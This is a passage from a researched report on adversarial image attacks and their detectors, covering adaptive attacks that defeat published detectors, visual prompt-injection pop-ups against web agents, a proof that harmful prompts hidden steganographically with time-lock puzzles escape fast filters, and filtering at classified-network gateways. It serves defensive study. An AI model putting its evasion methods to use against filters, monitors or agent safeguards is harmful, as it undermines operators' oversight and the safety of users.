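The detectors failed for several reasons. One relied on principal components, which are the patterns of variation in a set of images, ranked by importance. The least important patterns were far stronger in attacked digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image borders, which are almost always black in that collection and which the attacks had brightened slightly. The difference was specific to that collection and disappeared on photographs. Detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective group, plausibly because an attacker can fool the second network in the same way as the first.

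The randomized detector would have seemed fairly robust if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first adaptive attack, when it still caught 60% of the images. But they worked out why the calculation had stalled, changed the quantity the attack minimized, and succeeded 98% of the time.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence were testing it against adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using known techniques. Some were detectors and others were classifiers meant to resist attack. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

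One detector worked like feature squeezing, but added random noise to the image and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues tried to make adversarial images whose scores resembled those of a clean image from another class, and the detection rate fell to 17%. When they also accounted for the noise, it fell to zero, below the detector's false-positive rate on clean images.

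Another of the thirteen defenses checked speech recordings by transcribing the first part alone and comparing the result with the start of the full transcript, much as a temporal check on video compares a model's answers across frames. An attacker who targeted both transcripts at once evaded the check every time. The typical change needed rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. Consistency over time may be harder to fake in video, where the scene moves, but this result is a good reason for designers to test that instead of assuming it.

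Two versions of one defence still gave some protection. The better one had originally handled 55% of attacked images correctly at a 5% false-positive rate, and the new attack reduced this to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues had expected the defence to be robust because its design was simple and its creators had tested it carefully. But the creators' attack had wasted part of its budget fooling components that did not affect the decision.

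### Adaptive tests since 2025

Researchers again tested defences against fixed attacks when they turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for text models, most of which had near-zero reported attack success rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These results concern text, so they are weak evidence about any particular image detector, but they show that the same mistake has occurred in different periods and with different types of model.

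Some designers of image detectors now publish unfavourable results for their own detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 tests in which the attacker had full knowledge of both the detector and the classifier and could use perturbations of up to 8/255. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector alone gave a robust accuracy of 21% to 23%, so most attacks succeeded. This figure is more useful to a buyer than any detection rate against a fixed attack.

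The most recent broad comparison, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), covers AI agents that use websites. The attacks were visible pop-ups on web pages that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, but had buttons that led to an attacker's page or started a malicious download. A language model then rewrote the pop-ups using a description of the defence and feedback from the defence, with at most ten tries per page.

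SnapGuard, which inspects only the screenshot, weakened most when the pop-ups were adapted to evade detection. Against one type of agent, the attack success rate rose from 15.9% with fixed pop-ups to 80.6% with adapted ones. SnapGuard's alarms had come almost entirely from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which an attacker can easily change while keeping the same trick. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, also did poorly. The success rate on the same type of agent rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, but it was already high with fixed pop-ups, and DeAction raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

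The headline average success rate of about 92% can mislead, because the fixed pop-ups already succeeded about 90% of the time without any defence, and most of the defences hardly reduced that. The high success rates of adaptive attacks against those defences mainly show that the defences did not work even against the fixed pop-ups.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their attack pages. Attack success dropped to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The test of the retrained detector seems to have used the original pop-ups, since the success rates given for the detector before retraining match those from the fixed test. Some attacks might still succeed if the attacker adapted to the retrained detector.

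### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier it can be to spot a manipulated image than to label it correctly. The proof concerns classifiers that can reject an image instead of labelling it. Such a classifier is robust at distance ε for a clean image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr showed that it can be converted into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2.

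Given an image z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from x, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, return a random label.

The search in step 2 always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ first, but that doesn't matter. Distances add up at most, so

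distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, z) + distance(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The original system never accepts and mislabels an image within ε of x, so the label of x′ must be right. For example, suppose ε is 8 levels and a pixel starts at 120. If the attacker moves it to 124, the search covers values from 120 to 128, which are all within 8 levels of 120, where the system's guarantee applies.

Nobody can run this search in practice. With a radius of 4 levels, each pixel value has nine options, so the 150,528 values in CLIP's input give 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ candidates, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Because the detector is usually a neural network, no known shortcut is certain to find an accepted image.

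The result is still useful for checking published claims, because the new classifier needs no extra training data. Researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computation on each image, and the evidence suggests that the main limit is a lack of data. A claim of robust detection at 8/255 should therefore be about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at 4/255, which has been studied for longer and tested more thoroughly.

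Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He worked out from each paper's error rates how often the system must label a clean image correctly and also either reject or correctly label its altered versions, then compared the figure with the best classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the detection results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Four examples include some familiar methods:

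| Detector | Images | Distance | Accuracy implied by the detection results | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (straight-line distance) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Principal components | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Response to random noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

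The classifier figures are several years old, so a check today would need newer ones. The check can expose an implausible claim, but passing it does not prove that a claim is true. The noise detector in the last row passes, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

The same reasoning applies to newer results. If Wan and Yang's 99.97% detection rate held for every perturbation up to 3/255, it would imply a version of CLIP that loses almost no accuracy to perturbations up to 1.5/255, which would be a remarkable advance. More likely, the rate holds only for attacks like those they tested, which weren't designed to evade the detector.

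Results for certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a stated distance can succeed, fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr found had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject an image thus seems to double the change a system can withstand, which is a real gain but much smaller than most detector papers imply.

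The proof needs a measure of change that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two images is never longer than a route through a third. It does not cover visible patches, which people usually measure by area. It also assumes that each image has one correct label, which fits a classifier better than a vision-language model whose answer has changed only in tone.

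### How much a sender can hide

Steganography has limits of its own, and they do not depend on any particular detector. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hiding method by relative entropy, which compares the probabilities of two kinds of file. With P for the distribution of clean images and Q for that of images with payloads,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. No processing of an image can increase it, and a detector is just a way of processing an image into "clean" or "flagged". A detector with a false-positive rate of α and a detection rate of p must therefore satisfy

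α log₂(α/p) + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α)/(1 − p)] ≤ D(P‖Q).

When α is zero, this reduces to p ≤ 1 − 2⁻ᴰ. The highest possible detection rates are:

| Relative entropy D, in bits | With no false positives | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% |

When D is zero, no detector, including any invented later, can do better than flagging images at random. But nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so a sender can't calculate D for a real camera and prove that a payload is safe from detection.

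The square-root law follows from the same quantity if each pixel is independent of the others. Suppose a sender changes a small share q of n pixels. The relative entropy per pixel is roughly cq², where c depends on the hiding method and the kind of picture. Over the whole image, it adds up to

D ≈ cnq².

q must shrink in proportion to 1/√n to keep D fixed as the image grows, so the number of changed pixels, nq, grows only as √n. If 1,000 changes are safe in an image of one million pixels, 2,000 are safe in an image of four million, and the safe share falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) states this law as twice the bits for four times the image. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives a slightly higher limit, with √n changes hiding about √n log n bits, because the choice of which pixels to change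 also carries information.

The law favors the defender because the number of changes a sender can safely make grows more slowly than the amount of material. If the 108,000 frames in an hour of video were independent, a sender could safely make only about 330 times as many changes as in one frame. An analyst who pools results across frames will eventually detect a sender who changes every frame at the rate that was safe for one.

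The law has limits. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that it is not usable as it stands, because a smooth sky can hide much less data than foliage of the same size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) describes some models of steganography in which the payload can grow in direct proportion to image size. This is possible when the sender knows the statistics of clean images well enough to reproduce them exactly, so that c is effectively zero. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) derives a general formula, which allows for arbitrary detectors, for how much a sender can hide without detection.

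### What carries over to perturbations

Cachin's inequality holds for any two kinds of image, so it limits the detection of adversarial perturbations as well as hidden messages. The two problems differ in how close to zero an attacker can bring D, the relative entropy between the two kinds of image.

A payload affects only a program that holds the key, so the image can look statistically normal in every respect. In principle, the sender need not change any pixels. If a secret key assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible photograph, the sender can pick an unaltered one that gives the right bit. This is far too slow for long messages, but D is practically zero and no test of the image would detect the message.

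An attacker who wants a wrong answer can't make attacked images as a group statistically identical to clean ones, because the model is wrong about them far more often. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of clean photographs as a person would, and an attack makes it wrong 90% of the time. Someone who checked every picture and flagged each wrong label would catch 90% of the attacked images and flag 1% of the clean ones. By Cachin's inequality, the relative entropy D between clean and attacked images must then be at least 3.2 bits.

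The defender can run the same model, so half of this test is easy. The other half requires determining what the picture really shows, and a program that could always do that would be a classifier that no perturbation could fool. Tramèr's theorem describes the same obstacle. A payload can therefore be undetectable in principle, whereas a perturbation leaves evidence that present methods often cannot interpret.

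The square-root law applies less well to adversarial perturbations, because it limits the length of a hidden message and a perturbation doesn't carry a message. The attacker needs only one wrong answer from the model, whatever the size of the image. The law's reasoning about accumulating evidence does apply when someone alters many images or frames in a similar way.

Hidden instructions fall somewhere between the two. Clean photographs contain words too, but the defender can run the same model to read them.

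### Harmful inputs that a weaker filter cannot recognise

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines filters that inspect text prompts before a language model processes them. It proves that some language models accept harmful prompts that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle asks for

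r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times in succession, is divided by n. Here n is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows only n has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. With n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and gives 16. The maker of the puzzle knows that the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 can be replaced by its remainder on division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once.

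In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A text generator makes random choices as it writes, so the attacker uses these digits in place of its usual random numbers to produce a prompt that reads like an innocent one. This is in effect steganography, with the AI model as the recipient. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

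The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes a wide variety of innocent prompts and a filter significantly faster than the model. Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters when the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. They also show that filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them fail if a watermark (a hidden mark in generated text) can survive the rewriting, as some payloads survive JPEG compression.

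The largest gap between the theorem and practice is the model, which Ball and colleagues built for the proof. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. The theorem shows that some models cannot be protected this way, but not that any model in use is one of them.

Image filtering is even further from the theorem's setting. An ordinary image encoder does a fixed amount of work in a single pass and has no step that solves puzzles. A filter can usually run the same encoder, so it is not weaker than the component under attack. The theorem fits an AI agent better, because an agent can run programs for longer than the filter can, although the agent would still need an instruction to decode anything.

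### Secret and randomized detectors

Designers can respond in several ways, including keeping the detector secret, but the evidence for secrecy is mixed. Carlini and Wagner had an attacker train a copy of a detector on half of a training set, while the defender trained the real one on the other half. For one detector that examines values inside the classifier, 84% of the images that evaded the copy also evaded the real detector, and this rose to 98% when the attacker allowed somewhat larger changes to the images. An attacker who knows a detector's general design can therefore often evade it without knowing the details.

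Other results are more encouraging for the defender. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time unless the attacker's copy closely resembles the target. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images, a related task, and found that images made to evade one detector mostly evaded others of the same architecture family. Keeping an unusual design private probably stops some attackers, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee because designs leak and attackers have a long time to learn about a filter that is used for years.

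A randomized detector, such as MirrorCheck, changes some of its settings for every image. The best evidence for this approach is still Carlini and Wagner's result on photographs, where they needed a change five times as large. But the noise detector whose detection rate fell to zero was also randomized, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that randomness rarely helps unless it has a principled role in the design.

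Randomness can also give an attacker extra chances. If a detector catches a file 90% of the time and makes a new random choice each time, an attacker who submits the file ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. An operator can avoid this by deriving the random settings from the file's hash and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same result. A slightly changed copy would still get new settings, so the filter should also look for near-duplicates.

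### Ensembles, query limits and cost

When several detectors are combined, their false alarms add up, so the operator has to loosen each threshold. Against the first adaptive attack, the version of the noise detector with ten sources of noise caught 10% of images, compared with 17% for the version with one. In another of Carlini and Wagner's tests, a chain of detectors that rejected an image if any one of them flagged it would have rejected more than 90% of clean images. The results in *RAID* suggest that an ensemble is more useful if its members have very different architectures, though an attacker who knows them all can target them together.

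Query limits make it harder for an attacker to learn from the filter's replies, but they have to be strict, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker needed no more than ten attempts per page. That attacker also received unusually detailed feedback, in some cases the detector's full report. A filter that returns no explanation, or no reply at all, should be much harder to probe, but they did not test one. Their adapted pages also worked on other agents behind the same defences, with average success rates between 84% and 95%, so an attacker can refine a page against one agent and send only the final version to another.

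A related approach misleads attackers who adjust an image according to the model's scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) presents such a defence and tests it against an attacker who sometimes accepts a change that makes the attack worse, to avoid getting stuck. This was the defence's worst case, and it still did as well as the best earlier method. The defence is useful for services that return scores, but it does not help against attacks prepared on another model.

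Even an imperfect detector makes attacks more expensive, which may be enough to deter a casual attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that this added expense does not amount to security in the sense cryptographers use, because a well-funded attacker can easily pay for a cluster of processors for 24 hours.

Adaptive attacks used to depend more on skilled labour. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they could not be automated and always needed tuning by hand. In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues, in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents 51 implementations of published image defences to break, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. The models in that test are now several generations old, so the figure is probably much higher today. *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented algorithms for attacking language models, and that these algorithms outperformed more than 30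 existing ones. A shortage of experts may therefore not protect operators for long.

Few defences have held up under adaptive attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two: training a model on attacked images, and certified methods that average its answers over many noisy copies of the input. Training on attacked images takes a lot of computation for large models and lowers accuracy on clean images. Certified methods also need a lot of computation, and they usually guarantee protection only against small changes, which leaves out some larger ones that people still wouldn't notice.

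Pairing a detector with a hardened model may help, as it did in Schöttle and colleagues' tests on digits. The attack that defeated the noise detector made one picture produce the same internal scores as another, which is hard to do to a hardened model. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that others test the combination.

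## Filtering images and video that arrive over unclassified networks

An unclassified network is a government or military network that isn't allowed to carry information classified at levels such as Secret or Top Secret. It isn't open to the public, because it may carry sensitive material that law or policy restricts, such as personnel records. US agencies call this material controlled unclassified information. Staff can usually reach the internet from the network, so images and videos arrive from almost anywhere. A filter there normally has to accept files from strangers, and this is the situation that gives attackers the most freedom.

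### What reaches the models

Four common sources differ in what a filter's operator knows about them and in who could have altered the picture:

| Source | What the operator usually knows | Who could have altered the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | The account and the time of posting | Anyone who posted or reposted it |
| Commercial satellite images | The supplier, the sensor and the time of capture | Anyone with access to the file on its way to the user |
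| Files from partner organisations | The sender | The sender, or whoever supplied the sender |
| Drone video | The drone and its camera | Anyone with access to the video link, or anyone who can place a pattern in view |

An image from a known sender may still have an unknown origin. For example, a partner's report may include a photograph that someone copied from social media, leaving the filter with the partner's name but no information about the photograph's history.

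Satellite images are large, and shrinking them heavily exposes the model to image-scaling attacks. Cutting a 10,000 × 10,000 pixel scene into full-resolution tiles of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels avoids this, but the model then has to process 100 tiles.

GenAI.mil illustrates the potential volume of images. The US Department of Defense, now also called the War Department, launched the website for its staff in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, and says the ChatGPT version was built to support more than three million personnel. If a tenth of them uploaded one picture each working day, the site would receive 300,000 a day. Lopez mentions no image attacks on the platform.

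### Why open sources weaken a filter

Most of the detectors described so far compare a new image with clean images of the same kind, which an operator who collects open-source material often doesn't have. One social media account may post a phone photograph, a screenshot and a heavily edited picture on the same day. The method that adapts a steganalysis detector to new material needs a few hundred images with the same processing history, but such an account may supply only one or two.

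The operator can't do much to restrict which formats it accepts either. A gateway between two factory systems could accept only greyscale pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, but a team that studies social media would lose most of its material that way. Every extra format needs another decoder, and decoders can differ in how they treat transparency, colour and damaged data, so the filter and the model are more likely to get different pictures from the same file.

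Social media platforms commonly resize and recompress uploads, which destroys many fragile payloads and some perturbations before the filter receives the file. The same processing also blurs the statistical traces that detectors rely on and replaces the camera's JPEG settings with the platform's. An attacker can upload a test image, download the platform's version and check whether the hidden change still works. The manipulated files that reach a filter through a platform are therefore likely to include many built to survive compression.

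The original picture is usually missing too. An analyst who had it could find a perturbation by subtracting it from the received picture. Without it, the filter has to estimate what the clean picture looked like. An older copy from another website can help, but ordinary compression may have changed many of its pixels by several levels, enough to hide the perturbation. It makes more sense to run both copies through an image encoder and compare the outputs. Copies that look the same to a person should produce similar outputs, so a large gap would be a good reason to investigate. This comparison fails if the attacker published the picture first, because then no clean copy exists.

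Finally, attackers can test their images before sending them. They can download open encoders, buy some commercial filters and use the public versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The government versions may differ, but a perturbation doesn't need an exact match to work. In August 2026 tests by Jia and colleagues, two thirds of the transferred attacks steered commercial models that the attacker could not inspect. Most detection rates have fallen sharply when attackers could also test images against the filter.

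### What a signature proves

If the pixels are poor evidence, a signed record of where a picture came from may seem a better basis for trust. The best-known standard for such records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera or editing program attaches a record to the file, which can include the device, the time and any edits, and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software then makes three checks:

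1. It computes a hash of the picture and compares it with the hash in the record.
2. It uses the signer's public key to check the signature.
3. It checks that an authority the recipient trusts issued the certificate linking that key to the signer.

If all three checks succeed, the picture has not changed since it was signed, and whoever held the key vouched for the record. This helps detect tampering in transit, because even an invisible perturbation makes the first check fail.

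A signature does not show that an image was unmanipulated when it was signed. An attacker can perturb an image and sign it with their own certificate, or point a signing camera at a screen showing a manipulated picture. In both cases, every check succeeds. The certificate still identifies a signer, which gives investigators a lead unless the attacker stole the key.

A missing signature is very weak evidence of manipulation, because most harmless pictures have none either. Suppose 100 pictures in a million are manipulated, and that 3% of the clean pictures have a valid signature but none of the manipulated ones do. About 970,000 pictures are then unsigned, and the chance that one of them is manipulated is 1 in 9,700, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all the pictures. Ordinary recompression and screenshots also remove or break signatures.

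An unsigned file is a clear warning when it arrives in the name of a partner who has agreed to sign every file. Operators can also start their own provenance record. In May 2025, the British cyber security agency and its American, Australian and New Zealand counterparts advised organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to keep a cryptographically signed provenance database, according to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025). The advice covers data for training and operating AI systems in general. For incoming pictures, the details a gateway records when it quarantines an original could serve as the provenance record, although they cover only what happens after arrival.

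### Moving a file into a classified system

Some pictures have to move to a classified network, where analysts combine them with secret material. They pass through a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that inspects data moving between networks of different classification. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) says the gateway is meant to securely connect separate networks with different security policies and levels of trust. Bachicha, who leads work on these transfers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists data diodes (hardware that passes data in only one direction) and "sneakernet" (carrying data across by hand on a disk or memory stick) among the methods.

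Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) long recommended a standard pattern for importing data, which suppliers still describe in brochures such as *Secure UK government networks & systems*. Its main idea is to turn a complicated file into a simple one and then verify the simple one. A social media photograph of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels would go through roughly these steps:

1. The gateway on the unclassified side confirms that the file really is a JPEG, checks its size and scans it for known malware.
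2. A converter decodes the picture and writes a plain file that contains only the width, the height and the pixel values.
3. A data diode passes the plain file to the classified side.
4. A verifier there checks the file's structure (syntactic verification) and whether its contents make sense for this kind of transfer (semantic verification).
5. The gateway releases the file to a person or a model.

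In the syntactic check, the verifier confirms that exactly 1,000 × 1,000 × 3 = 3,000,000 bytes follow the width and height, one for each value in a colour picture of this size. If there are 3,000,200, it rejects the file. The semantic check depends on the transfer. For an aerial photograph that arrives with coordinates and a date, the verifier might confirm that the place is inside the area of interest and that the date isn't in the future.

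These steps protect well against a file built to take over the computer that opens it, but they do almost nothing about an adversarial perturbation. Every whole number from 0 to 255 is a legal pixel value, so a picture of a tank that a model misreads as an ambulance is still structurally valid. Its date and coordinates may also be correct. To reject the picture based on its meaning, the verifier would have to identify what it shows, which is the task the attacker has made the model fail at.

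The checks that a gateway can apply to a picture sort as follows:

| Check | What it examines | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| True file type and size | Structure | Disguised or oversized files |
| Conversion to plain pixels | Structure | Metadata and data after the end of the picture |
| Syntactic verification | Structure | Files that break the format's rules |
| Semantic verification of dates and coordinates | Meaning | Impossible or irrelevant values |
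| Text recognition on the model's copy | Meaning | Readable instructions |
| Tests on an image encoder's output | Meaning, as the model represents it | Some perturbations |
| Inspection by a person | Meaning | Visible content that does not belong |

*Content Filtering* (GCSB, 2025), part of New Zealand's official security manual, treats manual inspection as particularly important for image and multimedia files. Inspection is a sensible way to catch a photographed secret document or an offensive picture, but it can't be the main defence against changes designed to escape human notice.

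In May 2026, the NCSC published guidance describing a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. New patterns will gradually replace the older import pattern. The guidance contains six design principles, and the NCSC has promised template patterns for secure transfers, Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports. The pipeline approach suits AI models fairly well because an operator can add a text check or an encoder test as another function without redesigning the gateway.

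In the United States, an office of the National Security Agency develops the standards for cross-domain solutions and runs the government's testing programme for them. Its "Raise the Bar" strategy covers every cross-domain solution that protects the US government's classified information, as well as those for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Slides from CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, list a version of the office's design requirements dated July 2022, more than a year before popular chatbots began to accept images. A product that met those requirements has therefore not necessarily been tested against attacks on vision-language models.

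A detector on the unclassified side can reject a file before it reaches the classified side. But if the model on the classified side is itself secret, the detector has to use a stand-in encoder, which may react differently to the file. A detector on the classified side can read the real model's internal values, but only after the file has crossed. Running a check on each side is probably worthwhile, provided the second check finishes before the model can act on the file.

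The data diode also limits what a successful attack can achieve. A model instructed to email secrets to the attacker can't do so if the classified network has no route out. The attack could still make the model misread a picture, write a misleading summary or delete a file.

### When one picture in ten thousand is hostile

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a million pictures arrive, 100 of them manipulated, and the detector catches 93% of manipulated pictures with a false-positive rate of 5%. These rates are close to those Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported for one attack. The detector would flag about 93 manipulated pictures and 49,995 clean ones, so about one in 540 flagged pictures would be manipulated.

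In general, with π for the share of manipulated pictures, p for the detection rate and α for the false-positive rate,

share of flags that are right = πp / [πp + (1 − π)α].

When π is tiny, the false-positive rate matters far more than the last few points of detection. Raising the detection rate from 93% to 100% would catch seven more pictures and still leave only one flag in about 500 correct. Lowering the false-positive rate does much more:

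| False-positive rate | False alarms per million pictures | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 539 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 109 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The detection rate in the table is held at 93%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally misses more attacks. At the false-positive rate measured on photographs, Wan and Yang's detector for CLIP would raise about 270 false alarms per million images. If it also caught all 100 manipulated images, more than a quarter of its flags would be correct, but catching them all would be plausible only if the attackers did not try to evade the detector.

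A very low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, an operator would need to test about 30,000 clean pictures with no false alarms. The pictures should come from the feed that the filter will handle, but nobody can be certain that 30,000 pictures from strangers are all clean.

People cannot review all the flags by eye. At one minute each, 50,000 flags would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 working days. That time would be largely wasted, because a picture with an 8-level perturbation looks ordinary to a reviewer.

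Adding a second detector helps only if the two make different mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, requiring both to flag a picture would leave about 2,500 false alarms and 86 correct flags, so about one flag in 30 would be correct. Real detectors share some errors, so the gain would be smaller.

The operator can also filter each source separately. Suppose 100,000 of the million pictures come from anonymous accounts, and these include 99 of the 100 attacks. One in 55 flagged pictures in that group would be an attack, so further checks there would find ten times as many attacks per picture checked. The operator could then set a higher threshold for partners' files. However, attackers might learn that these files get a lighter check and send their pictures through a careless partner.

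A flag is most useful when it triggers an automatic response. The filter could send the flagged 5% for heavy cleaning, compare the model's answers before and after, and stop the model from acting on those pictures in the meantime. At 1.1 seconds per picture, the time one diffusion cleaner needed, 50,000 pictures would take one processor about 15 hours. The other 95% of clean pictures would skip this cleaning and keep their fine detail. A detector that is useless as an alarm can still be worthwhile for choosing which pictures to clean heavily, although seven of the 100 attacks would escape it.

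### A benchmark for satellite images

The most directly relevant recent test used satellite images. In June 2026, Zaveri and Maiya of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, published *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*. The paper compared 20 model designs on three kinds of manipulation: content made by image generators, pixel-level perturbations, and adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that confuse a model. Some of the models had ordinary training, some were trained on satellite images, and others were vision-language models.

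The models had to detect manipulation in an image and identify its type, which helps investigators decide where to look. A perturbation spread over a whole satellite image suggests that somebody changed the file after capture, so investigators should examine the supplier and the delivery route. A patch might be a pattern painted on the ground, in which case nobody changed the file.

The models had the most difficulty telling authentic images from ones with subtle perturbations, which are also the manipulation people are least able to see. Extra training on satellite images did not remove the problem. Generated content and patches were easier to separate when the test images resembled the training images.

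Performance was less reliable on unfamiliar variants of a manipulation and on images from outside the benchmark. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a model with a strong benchmark result may not screen reliably in operation. They also balanced the classes, which allows a fair comparison between models but does not reflect a feed in which one image in 10,000 is hostile. An operator would have to recalculate the share of flags that are correct for the real feed.

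### Patterns placed in the scene

All the checks on a file's history can detect manipulation only if someone altered the file. An attacker can instead place a pattern in front of the camera, without any access to the file. The camera records the scene accurately, a C2PA signature is valid, and subtracting the original reveals nothing because the file is the original.

The drone study *FlyTrap*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, shows how well this can work. Its researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, attacked drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each frame and moves so that the box keeps its size. The size of an object in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance:

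p = f × s / d,

where p is the object's length in pixels, s its real length, d its distance and f a constant for the camera. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone follows. The attacker opens an umbrella with a computed pattern, and the tracker locks on to a small part of it. A box at half its proper height makes a drone 12 metres away behave as though the person were 24 metres away, so it closes in to about 6 metres. If the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches, it continues until someone can catch it with a net or it hits the umbrella.

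The researchers first used patterns made for tracking models they could inspect. For two of these models, they designed the pattern to keep working as the drone came closer, and every test ended with the drone within half a metre. In these tests, an operator carried the drone by hand and moved it according to the tracker's box, so the results are stronger evidence of the pattern's effect on the tracker than of how a flying drone would behave.

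They then flew three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 metres | Came within 9 metres in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 metres | Crashed in 60% of flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 metres | Crashed in 80% of flights |

Only one printed pattern, which resembled a standing person, fooled these drones. Patterns made for a known model mostly failed against others. The attack worked well at up to about 20 metres and might work at 30 or 40. The percentages are rough because each drone made only ten flights, but they show clearly that the attack can work on commercially available drones. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on military uses because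 it does not intend its products for them.

The umbrella's pattern is visible, unlike a hidden perturbation in the usual sense, but it is disguised as an ordinary object. In a survey of 200 people, 5.9% found the pattern suspicious.

Detectors had trouble separating the attack from harmless behaviour. One defence compares the tracker's box with the results of an object detector and a model of human posture. It raised alarms on 88.8% of the basic attacks, but on only 52.4% after the researchers designed the pattern so that the results would agree. It also raised alarms on 66.3% of tests with a plain umbrella, so an operator could not simply lower the alarm threshold to catch more attacks.

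*FlyTrap* did not test a vision-language model that summarises drone footage, which is a much more complex system than a tracker. But it shows that a filter based on file history can't protect a model from manipulation of the scene being filmed. The remaining options are to look for unusual patterns in the scene or to compare the model's conclusion with another source of information. For example, a separate distance sensor would show that the drone was getting closer to the person.

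### RAND's case for worrying less

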